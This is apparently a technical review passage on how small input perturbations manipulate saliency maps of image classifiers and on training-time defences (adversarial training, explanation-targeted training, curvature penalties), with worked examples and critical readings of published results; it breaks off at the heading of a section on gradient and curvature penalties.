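# Adversarial training, curvature penalties and sharpness-aware minimisation as defences for saliency explanations, and what they cost

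## Why a saliency map can change when the prediction does not

A saliency map explains a single prediction of a neural network by scoring how much each feature of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph, influenced the output. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the image. A doctor may use the map to see which part of a pathology slide led a classifier to label it malignant, and a lender may use one to see why a model rated an applicant as a risk. Since 2017, researchers have shown that a change to the input too small to notice can substantially alter the map while the predicted class stays the same and, often, the class probabilities barely change.

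One response is to train the network so that its saliency maps are more stable. Adversarial training does this by using deliberately perturbed inputs. A second approach adds a penalty to the training loss for large or fast-changing input gradients. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is an optimiser that steers training towards weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. All three methods slow training, and why they might work depends on the geometry of the saliency map.

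### The map and the attack

The simplest saliency map is a gradient. If f(x) is the network's score for the class it predicts on input x, the map is the vector of partial derivatives ∇f(x), one per feature. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes with that feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied this to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. It remains the base case, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) calls it "vanilla gradient" and describes it as efficient but visually cluttered. Several more elaborate methods average or rescale the same gradients, so they share much of its behaviour.

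Computing a saliency map starts with a forward pass, which runs the input through the layers to the output. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers to obtain derivatives with respect to the input. Ordinary training also uses a backward pass, but the optimiser needs the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, which it uses to update them.

An explanation attack is a small input change δ that alters the saliency map as much as possible while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) search for the δ that maximises the difference between the maps at x and x + δ, without changing any pixel by more than ε or changing the predicted class.

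1. Compute the map of the original image and decide how it should change. The attacker may want to drain importance from the top-scoring pixels, shift the map's centre of mass, or draw importance into a chosen region.
2. Express that aim as a single number D, which grows as the map moves in the desired way.
3. Differentiate D with respect to the input. Since D depends on a gradient, this requires differentiating through a backward pass, a procedure known as double backpropagation.
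4. Move every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises D, then clip any pixel that has strayed further than ε from its original value.
5. Repeat, 300 times in their tests, and keep the image with the largest D among those that still receive the original label.

In one example, the network correctly classified a photograph as a trailer truck both before and after the attack, but the attack moved the focus of the saliency map from the truck to a cloud above it. Across 512 ImageNet photographs, the top-pixel and centre-of-mass attacks disturbed the maps far more than random noise of the same size, without changing the label or significantly changing the confidence.

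Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choosing. They minimised

‖m(x + δ) − t‖² + γ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²,

where m is the map, t the target map, g the vector of all the network's outputs and γ a weight that balances the two terms. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second holds the outputs in place. After a few thousand steps of gradient descent, an image of a dog produced the saliency map of a cat. They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods. Every image kept its class, and the median change in the output vector was of the order of 0.001.

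Both attacks require many steps and access to the network's weights. *eXIAA* (2025), which presents a more recent attack, calls these requirements stringent. Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK*, a systematisation of attacks on explanations, also includes adversaries who tamper with the model or the whole explanation system. Training for steadier maps protects only against changes to the input.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the change to the network, not to a fault in the explanation method. They argue that the gradient correctly measures the network's local sensitivity at both points, and that the maps differ because this sensitivity differs between two nearly identical inputs. If they are right, a defence should modify the network to control how quickly its gradient changes direction as the input changes.

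### Why curvature governs the damage

Let H be the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the input, with entries Hᵢⱼ = ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. For a small shift δ, a Taylor expansion gives both the change in the output and the change in the map:

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

The second line contains no gradient term, so for a given shift δ, the Hessian H alone determines how far the map moves, to first order. Because H is symmetric, the length of Hδ is at most the length of δ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of H, and a shift along the corresponding eigenvector reaches this bound. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, state the bound as a theorem for all shifts within a given radius, under the same first-order approximation.

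In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) bounded the change in the map without the approximation. The change equals the integral of the Hessian H along any path from the original input to the perturbed one. If the Frobenius norm of H (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) never exceeds some value H*, the map can change by at most H* times the length of the path. This bound is looser than one based on the largest eigenvalue, because the Frobenius norm is never smaller than that eigenvalue and can be much larger.

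The two Taylor lines also show why the prediction can stay almost the same. Suppose an attacker picks a shift δ of length ε at right angles to the gradient, along a direction with curvature λ. The term ∇f·δ is then zero, so the output changes by only ½λε², while the map changes by λε. Halving ε halves the change in the map but quarters the change in the output, so with small shifts an attacker can alter the map a great deal with very little effect on the prediction.

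A function of two variables makes this concrete:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ½k·x₂²

Its gradient is (1, k·x₂). At the origin the map is (1, 0), so x₁ gets all the importance. The Hessian has k in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere, so its largest eigenvalue is k when k > 0. Now suppose x₂ shifts by 0.1.

| Curvature k | Map at the origin | Map after the shift | Rotation of the map | Change in output |
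|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 45° | 0.05 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | about 6° | 0.005 |

With k = 10, a feature that had no importance now has as much as x₁. The attacker can also return f to exactly zero by moving x₁ by −0.05 at the same time. The map stays at (1, 1) because the gradient does not depend on x₁.

That combined move follows a level curve of f, a line along which the output is constant. The gradient is perpendicular to this curve at every point, so the map turns at the same rate as the curve. Dombrowski and colleagues used this geometry in 2019 to bound the change in the unit-length map by the largest curvature of the level surface times the distance travelled along it.

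When maps are scaled to unit length, their change also depends on the length of the gradient. If x₁ is replaced with 0.1·x₁ in the example and k = 1, the same shift of 0.1 in x₂ takes the map from (0.1, 0) to (0.1, 0.1). This is a rotation of 45°, compared with 6° before, even though the Hessian is the same, because the same change rotates a shorter gradient further. Lower curvature therefore guarantees a smaller change in the raw map, but it guarantees a smaller rotation only if the gradient does not shrink as well.

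In the example, the map is most fragile along x₂, which is at right angles to x₁, the direction in which the prediction is most fragile. The two directions need not be perpendicular in general. They coincide in a one-layer model, f = g(w·x), where the gradient is always a multiple of w, so an attack can change the map's length but not its direction, except possibly by reversing its sign. For a deeper network, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the two directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal.

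They also argued that fragility grows with the number of input features, because many tiny shifts, one per pixel, can add up to a large change in the gradient. The maps of the small CIFAR-10 images were indeed harder to attack than those of the larger ImageNet images, but the two tests also used different networks.

### Networks made of ReLUs

Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, x). A network made of ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into pieces and computes a different linear function on each. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) gives the logits (the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities) as Wᵀx + b at any input not on a boundary between pieces. The second derivatives of a linear function are zero, so the input Hessian of a logit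 is zero almost everywhere, and by the Taylor argument the saliency map should not change at all.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a ReLU network's prediction as piecewise linear and its map as piecewise constant, so crossing a boundary between linear pieces switches the map abruptly while the output barely changes. In a variant of the earlier example, f = x₁ + max(0, x₂ − 0.05) and x₂ again moves from 0 to 0.1. The map goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and the output rises by 0.05, as with k = 10, but the Hessian is zero at both ends because all the curvature is at the kink, x₂ = 0.05. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) treat the second derivative of a ReLU as an infinitely narrow spike at the kink. This extends their bound to ReLU networks, where it depends only on the size of the weights.

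Attackers meet the same difficulty in step 3 of the procedure above, where the derivative of the map is zero and gives no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues and, in 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues both got round this by replacing each ReLU with softplus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βx)), a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as β grows and whose second derivative never exceeds β/4. They searched for the perturbation on the smooth copy and then applied it to the original ReLU network, where it still worked. Wang and colleagues point out that a defender who wants to penalise the Hessian of the logits while training a ReLU network also has no gradient to follow.

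Log-probabilities offer a way out for both sides. The log-probability of class i is its logit minus a term that depends on all the logits:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The gradient of log pᵢ is the gradient of logit i minus the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. Inside one linear piece of the network, the logit gradients are constant, but the probabilities change with the input, so the weighted average changes too. The Hessian of −log pᵢ within that piece is Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where each row of J is the input gradient of one logit and p is the vector of class probabilities. This Hessian is generally nonzero, but it approaches zero as the probability of one class approaches 1.

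*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) computes its maps from negative log-probabilities partly for this reason, since an attack can then work on a ReLU network without replacing its activations. The formula still does not capture the jumps between pieces. With only two classes, it also does not capture any rotation. Inside a piece, the map is then always a multiple of the difference between the two logit gradients, so only its length can change.

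### Measuring how far a map moves

Noppel and Wressnegger found that authors use the same phrase for different notions of robustness, so saying that a method makes maps "more robust" means little without saying how robustness was measured. Here, explanation robustness means how little the map changes when the input changes slightly, in the worst case unless stated otherwise.

To compute a sensitivity score R, Mehrpanah and colleagues scale the maps at x and x + δ to unit length and search for the shift δ, within a fixed radius, that maximises the distance between them. If the angle between the maps is α, this distance is 2·sin(α/2), which is 0 for maps that point the same way, about 1.41 for maps at right angles and 2 for opposite maps. They apply a small penalty, 0.0001 times the change in the log-probabilities, to discourage shifts that alter the prediction. A lower R means a steadier map.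 In the two-variable example, with a radius of 0.1 and the negligible penalty left out, R is 0.77 for k = 10 and 0.10 for k = 1.

For a real network, R is the largest distance an attack finds, and a stronger attack might find a larger one. Scores are comparable only when the attack settings match.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the unnormalised map when the input moves within a given radius. It is 1 and 0.1 for the two values of k. They point out that it never exceeds the radius times the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of map change to input change nearby. They also note that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score, even if it is useless.

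Distances weight all features equally, but people tend to look at the few brightest spots. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that are still in the top k after the perturbation (k here is a count, not the curvature in the example). Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares the order of all the features and runs from 1 for an identical order to −1 for a reversed one.

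Overlap and distance can rank the same saliency maps in opposite orders. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) shows two perturbed versions of one image. The map closer to the original in distance kept 36% of the top 50 features, while the more distant map kept 92%. A defence can therefore score well on R and poorly on overlap.

The remaining choice is whether to measure worst-case sensitivity, which is the most an attacker could change the map, or average-case sensitivity, which is the typical effect of random noise. In the two-variable example with k = 10, a shift of length 0.1 in a random direction rotates the map by about 31° on average, not far below the worst case of 45°. If we add 150,000 features that have no effect on f, roughly the number of values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the worst case is still 45°, but a random shift of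 the same length barely changes x₂ and rotates the map by less than a fifth of a degree on average. In high dimensions, a map can therefore be stable under random noise and still be vulnerable to attack.

Even random noise, the easier test, can change a real network's saliency map. When Ghorbani and colleagues moved every pixel up or down at random by 8 units, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Moving every pixel by the full amount adds up to a large perturbation, and a real network presumably curves in many directions, not just one. In 2020 Dombrowski and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At noise levels between 0.5% and 2.5% of the input range, accuracy fell only mildly, but the correlation between the original and perturbed maps dropped significantly. They used this test to judge their defences, so their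 experiments show average-case gains, although their bound covers the worst case.

### Where a defence can act

The attacker chooses the shift δ in the curvature bound, and training determines the other factor, the Hessian, through the weights. Standard adversarial training perturbs each training input to raise the loss and then trains the network on the result. An explanation-targeted version perturbs the input to change the map instead. Gradient-norm and Hessian penalties add a term to the loss that grows with the size of the input gradient or the input Hessian.

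SAM moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours solutions with low parameter sharpness, where the loss rises slowly as the weights move. A saliency map depends on derivatives with respect to the input rather than the weights, so SAM can steady the map only to the extent that flatness with respect to the weights carries over to the input.

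## Adversarial training, on predictions and on explanations

Adversarial training started as a defence for predictions. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image, and training a network on images altered in this way makes it harder to fool. The standard procedure does not compute saliency maps, so it can stabilise them only by changing the network's gradient and curvature near the training inputs.

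### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss ℓ(x, y; θ) over inputs x with labels y. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has shifted each input by up to ε. Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, write the objective in essentially this form:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

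The attacker solves the maximisation inside the brackets, and the trainer minimises the result. For a deep network no formula gives the inner maximum, so training approximates it. The approximation that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step.

1. Run a forward and a backward pass to obtain ∇ℓ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
2. Shift every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss: δ = ε·sign(∇ℓ).
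3. Compute the loss at x + δ and update the weights to lower it.

The sign rule applies when the change to each feature is limited separately. If the limit is on the length of the whole shift, the step is δ = ε∇ℓ/‖∇ℓ‖. When the loss is linear around x, each rule increases the loss as much as its limit allows.

On a curved loss, one long step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps of size η and recomputes the gradient each time:

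xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + η·sign(∇ℓ(xᵗ, y; θ)) )

The projection Π moves the point back whenever a step takes it outside the permitted region. After the last step, the trainer updates the weights using the final point. Madry and colleagues built their widely used 2017 version of adversarial training on this attack. Ten inner steps are common, and each one adds a forward and a backward pass to training.

The inner step is closely related to the saliency map. Mangla and colleagues show that, for a locally linear classifier with two classes, the smallest input change that flips the prediction points in the opposite direction to the predicted class's saliency map. They argue that this direction is a reasonable approximation when there are more classes. When they subtracted ε times the sign of the map from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, accuracy fell for both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained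 one. A prediction attack therefore moves the input roughly opposite to the map, whereas an explanation attack moves it in whichever direction changes the map fastest.

### What the inner maximum penalises

A second-order expansion shows what the trainer is paying for. Let G be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. This differs from H, which belongs to the class score f. For a small shift,

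ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ·δ + ½ δᵀGδ.

Let u be the unit vector along ∇ℓ. The one-step attack under a length limit is δ = εu, and substituting it gives

ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ‖ + ½ε²·uᵀGu.

To this order, one-step adversarial training minimises the ordinary loss plus two terms. One grows with the size of the input gradient, and the other is the curvature of the loss along the attack direction u. The formula does not include curvature in any other direction.

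The link to the saliency map is looser still, because these are derivatives of the loss and the map is the gradient of the score. Take a two-class network with the logistic loss, an input from the positive class, and p as the probability the network gives that class. Then

∇ℓ = −(1 − p)∇f

G = p(1 − p)∇f∇fᵀ − (1 − p)H.

The factor 1 − p multiplies the whole expression, so training on an input that the network already classifies with 99% confidence penalises the score's gradient about one-fiftieth as strongly as training on an input at 50%. With the minus sign in front of H, upward curvature of the score along the attack direction lowers the adversarial loss for a positive example, so training on that example penalises only downward curvature. Training on a negative example penalises only upward curvature. An explanation attack, however, can exploit curvature of either sign.

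PGD takes several steps, so it can account for curvature that a single step misses. The shift δ that maximises the quadratic approximation under a length limit satisfies (μI − G)δ = ∇ℓ, where μ is at least as large as the top eigenvalue of G and makes δ the right length. Solving for δ divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector of G by μ minus the corresponding eigenvalue, which magnifies the components along strongly curved directions. If the gradient has no component along a curved direction, the best shift leaves that direction out until its curvature passes a threshold.

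Yeh and colleagues avoid the approximation and prove a bound on the adversarial loss. For a two-class network with a logistic loss and a score f that is twice differentiable,

E[max ℓ(x + δ)] ≤ E[ℓ(x)] + ε·E‖∇f(x)‖_* + ½ε²·E[max ‖H(x + δ)‖],

where both maxima run over shifts no larger than ε. The starred norm is the largest change that a shift of size 1 can cause in a linear function with that gradient. It equals the ordinary length of the gradient when the limit is on the length of the shift, and the sum of the absolute entries when the limit is on each feature.

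The proof starts by writing f(x + δ) exactly as f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ plus a double integral of δᵀHδ along the line from x to x + δ. The gradient term is at most ε‖∇f(x)‖_*, and the integral is at most ½ε² times the largest Hessian norm in the region. Since the logistic loss never changes faster than the score, the same bound applies to the change in the loss.

Yeh and colleagues infer from a theorem that adversarial training in effect minimises a loss with gradient and Hessian penalties, and so should produce smooth gradients. The theorem guarantees only that a network with a low ordinary loss, small gradients and low curvature has a low adversarial loss. It does not establish their inference, because a network can have a low adversarial loss without low curvature.

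The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ½k·x₂² is a counterexample. For a positive example at the origin, the attacker tries to lower f. Any move along x₂ raises f, so the worst shift is −ε along x₁ for every k. The adversarial loss at the origin is therefore the same for k = 1 and k = 10,000, but the right-hand side of the bound grows in proportion to the curvature once k is large.

### Directions that a prediction attack leaves out

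The same function shows how an explanation attack can get past adversarial training. The gradient at the origin is (1, 0), so a one-step attack under either rule moves only along x₁ and is unaffected by the curvature in x₂. PGD that starts exactly at the origin also stays on the x₁ axis, because the second component of the gradient, k·x₂, is zero there.

A random starting point takes the attack off the axis, but this helps only in some cases. For a positive example, each step that lowers f moves x₂ back towards zero. For a negative example, the attacker wants to raise f, and the curvature helps. Even then, if the length of the shift is limited to ε, shifting only x₁ remains the best choice until k exceeds 1/ε. With ε = 0.1 that threshold is 10, and at that curvature a shift of 0.1 along x₂ turns the saliency map by 45°. An attacker can therefore change the saliency map of a network whose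 training never penalised the curvature that makes the change possible.

Varied training data closes part of the gap. For example, the training inputs might include the points (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), where the gradients are (1, 0.1k) and (1, −0.1k). These gradients have length 1.41 when k = 10 and about 1.005 when k = 1. At k = 10 the one-step attack now moves diagonally and can change f by about 40% more, to first order, than at k = 1. Training therefore favours a smaller k, even though the attack is still aimed only at the prediction.

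This also works for real networks, because two short gradients cannot be far apart. If training shortens the gradient at every input in a neighbourhood, it also limits how much the raw map can change between those inputs. It does not limit rotation as directly, because a short gradient turns more easily than a long one. Adversarial training reduces both gradient size and some of the curvature, so its effect on a unit-length score such as R depends on which falls further. Its effect also depends on the data. Although the photographs in a training set vary in many directions, an explanation attack can choose directions in which they hardly vary.

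### Attacking the map during training

Explanation-targeted adversarial training changes what the inner step maximises. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, train with the objective

min_θ E[ ℓ(x, y; θ) + λ‖m(x) − m(x̃)‖² ],

where m is the saliency map, x̃ is a copy of x that an explanation attack has perturbed, and λ sets how much weight the trainer gives to a steady map. They adapt the attack from Ghorbani and colleagues to a limit ρ on the length of the shift. For each training image it works as follows.

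1. Draw a random shift of length ρ, and redraw if it changes the predicted class.
2. Add up the importance that the map of the shifted image still gives to the pixels that ranked highest in the original map.
3. Move the image in the direction that reduces this total, then bring it back within distance ρ of the original and within the valid range of pixel values.
4. If the move changes the predicted class, halve the step and try again. The search can then approach the decision boundary without crossing it.
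5. Take up to 15 steps from each of three random starts, and keep the image with the lowest total.

The trainer then updates the weights to reduce the combined loss and generates new perturbations for the next batch. Both the attack and the weight update need double backpropagation, so the network uses softplus activations.

In the two-variable example, an attack that maximises the distance between raw gradient maps finds the curvature in x₂ even if the origin is the only training point. This distance is k|δ₂|, where δ₂ is the shift in x₂, so the attack pushes δ₂ to its limit of 0.1. The penalty is then λ·(0.1k)², which is λ for k = 10 and 0.01λ for k = 1. Such an attack has to start from a random offset because the distance is at its minimum, zero, at the input itself, and its derivative there gives no direction to follow.

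For a small radius, explanation-targeted training on squared distance therefore approximates a penalty on the square of the input Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue. It uses an attack instead of calculating the eigenvalue explicitly.

Levine and colleagues tested their scheme in 2019 on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained a small convolutional network for 30 epochs on 48,000 images. The attack could move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 10 standard deviations of pixel intensity, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.36 standard deviations. They measured the overlap between the top quarter of pixels in the saliency maps before and after the attack, which would be about 25% by chance for two unrelated maps. An ordinarily trained network kept 57.3% of its top pixels, and explanation-targeted training raised this to more than 80%.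 Classification accuracy fell only slightly, even when λ was very large.

The gain is substantial, but the test used the same attack as the training. A different attack might do more damage, and MNIST is far easier than photographs. Levine and colleagues also point out that this training has no guarantee, unlike their main proposal, which averages thresholded maps over many noisy copies of the input and does not change the network.

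A second design from 2019 ties the explanation term more closely to the prediction loss. *Robust Attribution Regularization*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, uses integrated gradients, an explanation method that averages the gradient along a straight path and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that the feature travelled. The usual path runs from a blank baseline to the input. Here it runs from the training input x to a perturbed input x′, and the gradient is that of the loss:

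IGᵢ(x, x′) = (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) × (average of ∂ℓ/∂xᵢ along the line from x to x′)

The entries of this vector add up to ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x), so maximising their sum in the inner step gives ordinary adversarial training. The IG-NORM version of the method instead adds the largest value of ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁, the sum of the absolute entries, to the ordinary loss. The IG-SUM-NORM version maximises ℓ(x′) + β‖IG(x, x′)‖₁, where β sets the balance between the prediction and the explanation.

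Absolute values matter because signed contributions can cancel. In the earlier example with k = 10, with f standing in for the loss, moving from the origin to (−0.05, 0.1) turns the map by 45° but leaves f unchanged. The IG entries are −0.05 and 0.05. They sum to zero, so ordinary adversarial training does not penalise the shift, but their absolute values sum to 0.1.

In 2021 Ivankay and colleagues put such methods into a common framework, *FAR*. Training minimises the largest dissimilarity between maps in a neighbourhood of each input, for any chosen explanation method and measure of dissimilarity. The attack and the training penalty can use different measures. In Levine and colleagues' scheme, for example, the attack lowers the importance of the top pixels, while the penalty is a squared distance.

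Later tests support the 2019 approach on small image sets. Wang and colleagues found in 2020 that IG-NORM training resisted the top-pixel attack of Ghorbani and colleagues. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary, PGD and IG-SUM-NORM training on a dataset of flower photographs. PGD and IG-SUM-NORM training both produced steadier integrated-gradients maps than ordinary training. PGD training never uses the map, so this result also raises the question of how much explanation-targeted training adds.

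### Whether robust predictions bring robust maps

Attacking the saliency map during training would be unnecessary if networks that resist attacks on their predictions always had stable maps. Several groups have argued that the two kinds of robustness are closely linked. According to Kamath and colleagues, Chalasani and colleagues proved in 2020 that adversarial training with a limit on the change to each feature leads to stable integrated gradients. Mangla and colleagues found a link in the other direction. Perturbing training images according to a saliency map, or even a box drawn around the object, made the network's predictions more robust.

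The largest reported gain in map stability comes from Yeh and colleagues. They trained a network on MNIST with PGD and measured the largest change in its maps across 50 random shifts of the image, each of up to 0.1 per pixel. For the gradient multiplied by the image, this change fell from 2.32 with ordinary training to 0.21 with PGD, an elevenfold reduction. Integrated gradients improved about as much, from 2.05 to 0.16. KernelSHAP, which estimates importance from the network's outputs rather than its gradients, fell only from 0.35 to 0.23.

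The elevenfold figure is less reliable than it looks. The paper's main results give the same method a score of 0.56 on an ordinary MNIST network, and the reduction from that baseline is less than threefold. The elevenfold figure also starts from a score above 2, although Yeh and colleagues state that they scaled the maps to unit length, and two unit-length vectors cannot be more than 2 apart. The 50 shifts were random, so the experiment is better evidence of typical than of worst-case stability.

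Levine and colleagues ran the corresponding worst-case test, also on MNIST, and found almost no benefit. They trained a network to resist prediction attacks and then attacked its saliency maps. The maps kept 58.5% of their top pixels, compared with 57.3% for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network's maps looked cleaner before the attack, but they were barely more stable under it. The two MNIST experiments can't be compared directly because they use different training attacks, explanation methods and measures. Both fit the pattern in the two-variable example, where training on prediction attacks can leave the network unchanged in the one direction that an explanation attack needs.

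Kamath and colleagues found a clearer benefit from adversarial training. Under the top-pixel attack, integrated-gradients maps changed less for PGD-trained networks than for ordinary ones on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB and the flower photographs. Integrated gradients average over a path and may respond differently from the plain gradient that Levine and colleagues attacked.

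The benefit did not carry over consistently to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Kamath and colleagues applied random-sign perturbations to the images and compared two versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They measured ordinary top-k overlap and a more lenient version, which counts a top pixel as preserved if the other map has a top pixel within three pixels of it.

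| Explanation method | Overlap, ordinary training | Overlap, PGD training | Lenient overlap, ordinary | Lenient overlap, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 38% | 17% | 79% | 72% |
| Integrated gradients | 26% | 19% | 71% | 73% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 56% | 76% | 97% |

The effect of adversarial training on a saliency map depends on the method used to produce the map. PGD training more than halved the overlap for the plain gradient but nearly doubled it for DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input.

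The lenient measure narrows the difference for the plain gradient and reverses it for integrated gradients, but scattered maps can score highly on it by chance. With 1,000 top pixels, the number Kamath and colleagues use in other ImageNet tests, the 7 by 7 windows around scattered pixels can cover up to 49,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The table also covers only random perturbations, so it does not show how the two networks compare under a deliberate attack on ImageNet.

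### The 2024 dispute

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) challenge the link most directly in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*. They cite Boopathy and colleagues (2020) and Huang and colleagues (2023) as holding that the two kinds of robustness rise together. In their own experiments, they use a targeted attack that perturbs one image to make its map resemble that of a second image. They measure explanation robustness by the squared distance between the two maps when the attack ends, so a larger distance counts as more robust.

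To keep the number of image pairs manageable, they grouped CIFAR-10 images into 10 clusters, selected 15 from each, and attacked all 22,350 ordered pairs. They then varied the robustness of the network's predictions with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds an α-weighted penalty to the ordinary loss for differences between predictions on clean and attacked images. Adversarial accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under a prediction attack.

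| α | Adversarial accuracy | Distance before the attack (×10⁻⁷) | Distance after the attack (×10⁻⁷) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.4 | 6.2 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 23.6% | 16.6 | 10.6 | 64% |
| 2 | 31.8% | 17.3 | 11.0 | 63% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 18.6 | 11.6 | 62% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the maps of the adversarially trained networks were simply further apart before the attack. The final distance nearly doubles between α = 0 and α = 10, which makes the two kinds of robustness appear to rise together. But the starting distance rises by almost the same proportion, and the attack closes a similar share of it for every network.

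Earlier work had found that networks with robust predictions have a classification loss that changes little as the input moves. As a second test, Chen and colleagues looked for similar flatness in the explanation loss, the squared distance to the target map. They plotted this loss as they moved the input along a random direction, and saw no difference in flatness between the TRADES networks. Because the directions were random, the plots could look alike even if the networks differed greatly in the worst case.

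For a plain gradient map m and a target t, the gradient of the explanation loss with respect to the input is 2H(m − t), where H is the input Hessian. The slope of the loss therefore depends on both the input curvature and the distance between the map and its target. A network whose maps lie far apart can have a steep explanation loss even when its input curvature is modest.

For their main experiment, Chen and colleagues built a training method, SEP, to change the landscape directly. It adds λ‖m(x + ζ) − m(x)‖² to the loss of PGD adversarial training, where m is the saliency map and ζ is random Gaussian noise. A positive λ penalises changes in the map under noise, which flattens the landscape, while a negative λ rewards them and sharpens it. They tested SEP on several networks and five small-image datasets. The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the gradient multiplied by the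 input as the map.

| Training | Adversarial accuracy | Distance before (×10⁻⁷) | Distance after (×10⁻⁷) | Least movement of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 14.0 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| PGD | 29.1% | 32.0 | 21.9 | 1.0 |
| PGD with flattening | 29.7% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| PGD with sharpening | 29.3% | 70.2 | 36.3 | 2.4 |

The three PGD networks have nearly the same adversarial accuracy, but the remaining distance ranges from 8.0 to 36.3. On this measure, the sharpened network is the most robust and the flattened one is less robust than the plain PGD network. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial robustness and explanation robustness are not inherently linked, and that explanation robustness comes from a large starting distance rather than a flat landscape. An analysis of the 20 largest eigenvalues of the explanation loss confirmed that SEP had changed the landscape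 as intended.

The ranking uses an unusual definition of stability, based on how far a map ends up from the attacker's target rather than how far it moves. A map can move a long way and still end far from a distant target, or barely move and end close to a target that was nearby from the start. Sample maps from the study show how this can happen. The flattened network's maps spread importance over many pixels, so two of them overlap substantially before any attack, while the sharpened network's maps concentrate it on a few pixels and rarely overlap.

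The published distances allow a rough check on stability itself. By the triangle inequality, a map's distance to its target cannot shrink by more than the map moves. The square root of the starting value minus the square root of the final value is therefore a lower limit on how far the maps moved, as a root mean square over all pairs. The last column of the table gives this limit, in units of the square root of 10⁻⁷. The order is now reversed, with the lowest limit for the flattened network and the highest for the sharpened one, as the curvature argument would predict. The actual movements could be larger, so these limits do not prove that flattening made the maps steadier, but they do remove the grounds for saying that it made them less steady.

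The same calculation gives mixed results for PGD training alone. The limit falls from 1.3 with ordinary training to 1.0 for ResNet-18, but rises from 0.7 to about 1.5 for a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The second comparison is uncertain because the PGD-trained network's final distance is 6.906 in one of the paper's tables and 6.206 in another.

There are other reasons to treat the study's results with caution. The sharpened ResNet-18 classifies only 39% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 67% for plain PGD training, so it is hardly usable. On Fashion-MNIST, the small PGD-trained network is more accurate on attacked images (74%) than on clean ones (63%), which means the attack did not find the worst case. The paper also concludes that SEP improves explanation robustness by flattening the landscape, which contradicts its own results on the measure it uses.

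Under the changed definition, networks that resist prediction attacks about equally well can still have saliency maps that differ greatly in stability. Among the three PGD networks, adversarial accuracy differs by less than one percentage point, while the final distance differs more than fourfold and the minimum movement almost fourfold. A developer therefore cannot infer the stability of a network's saliency maps from its adversarial accuracy. This is compatible with the finding that adversarial training often makes maps more stable than ordinary training does, as it did for integrated gradients on the four smaller datasets that Kamath and colleagues tested under attack.

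## Penalising gradient size and curvature directly

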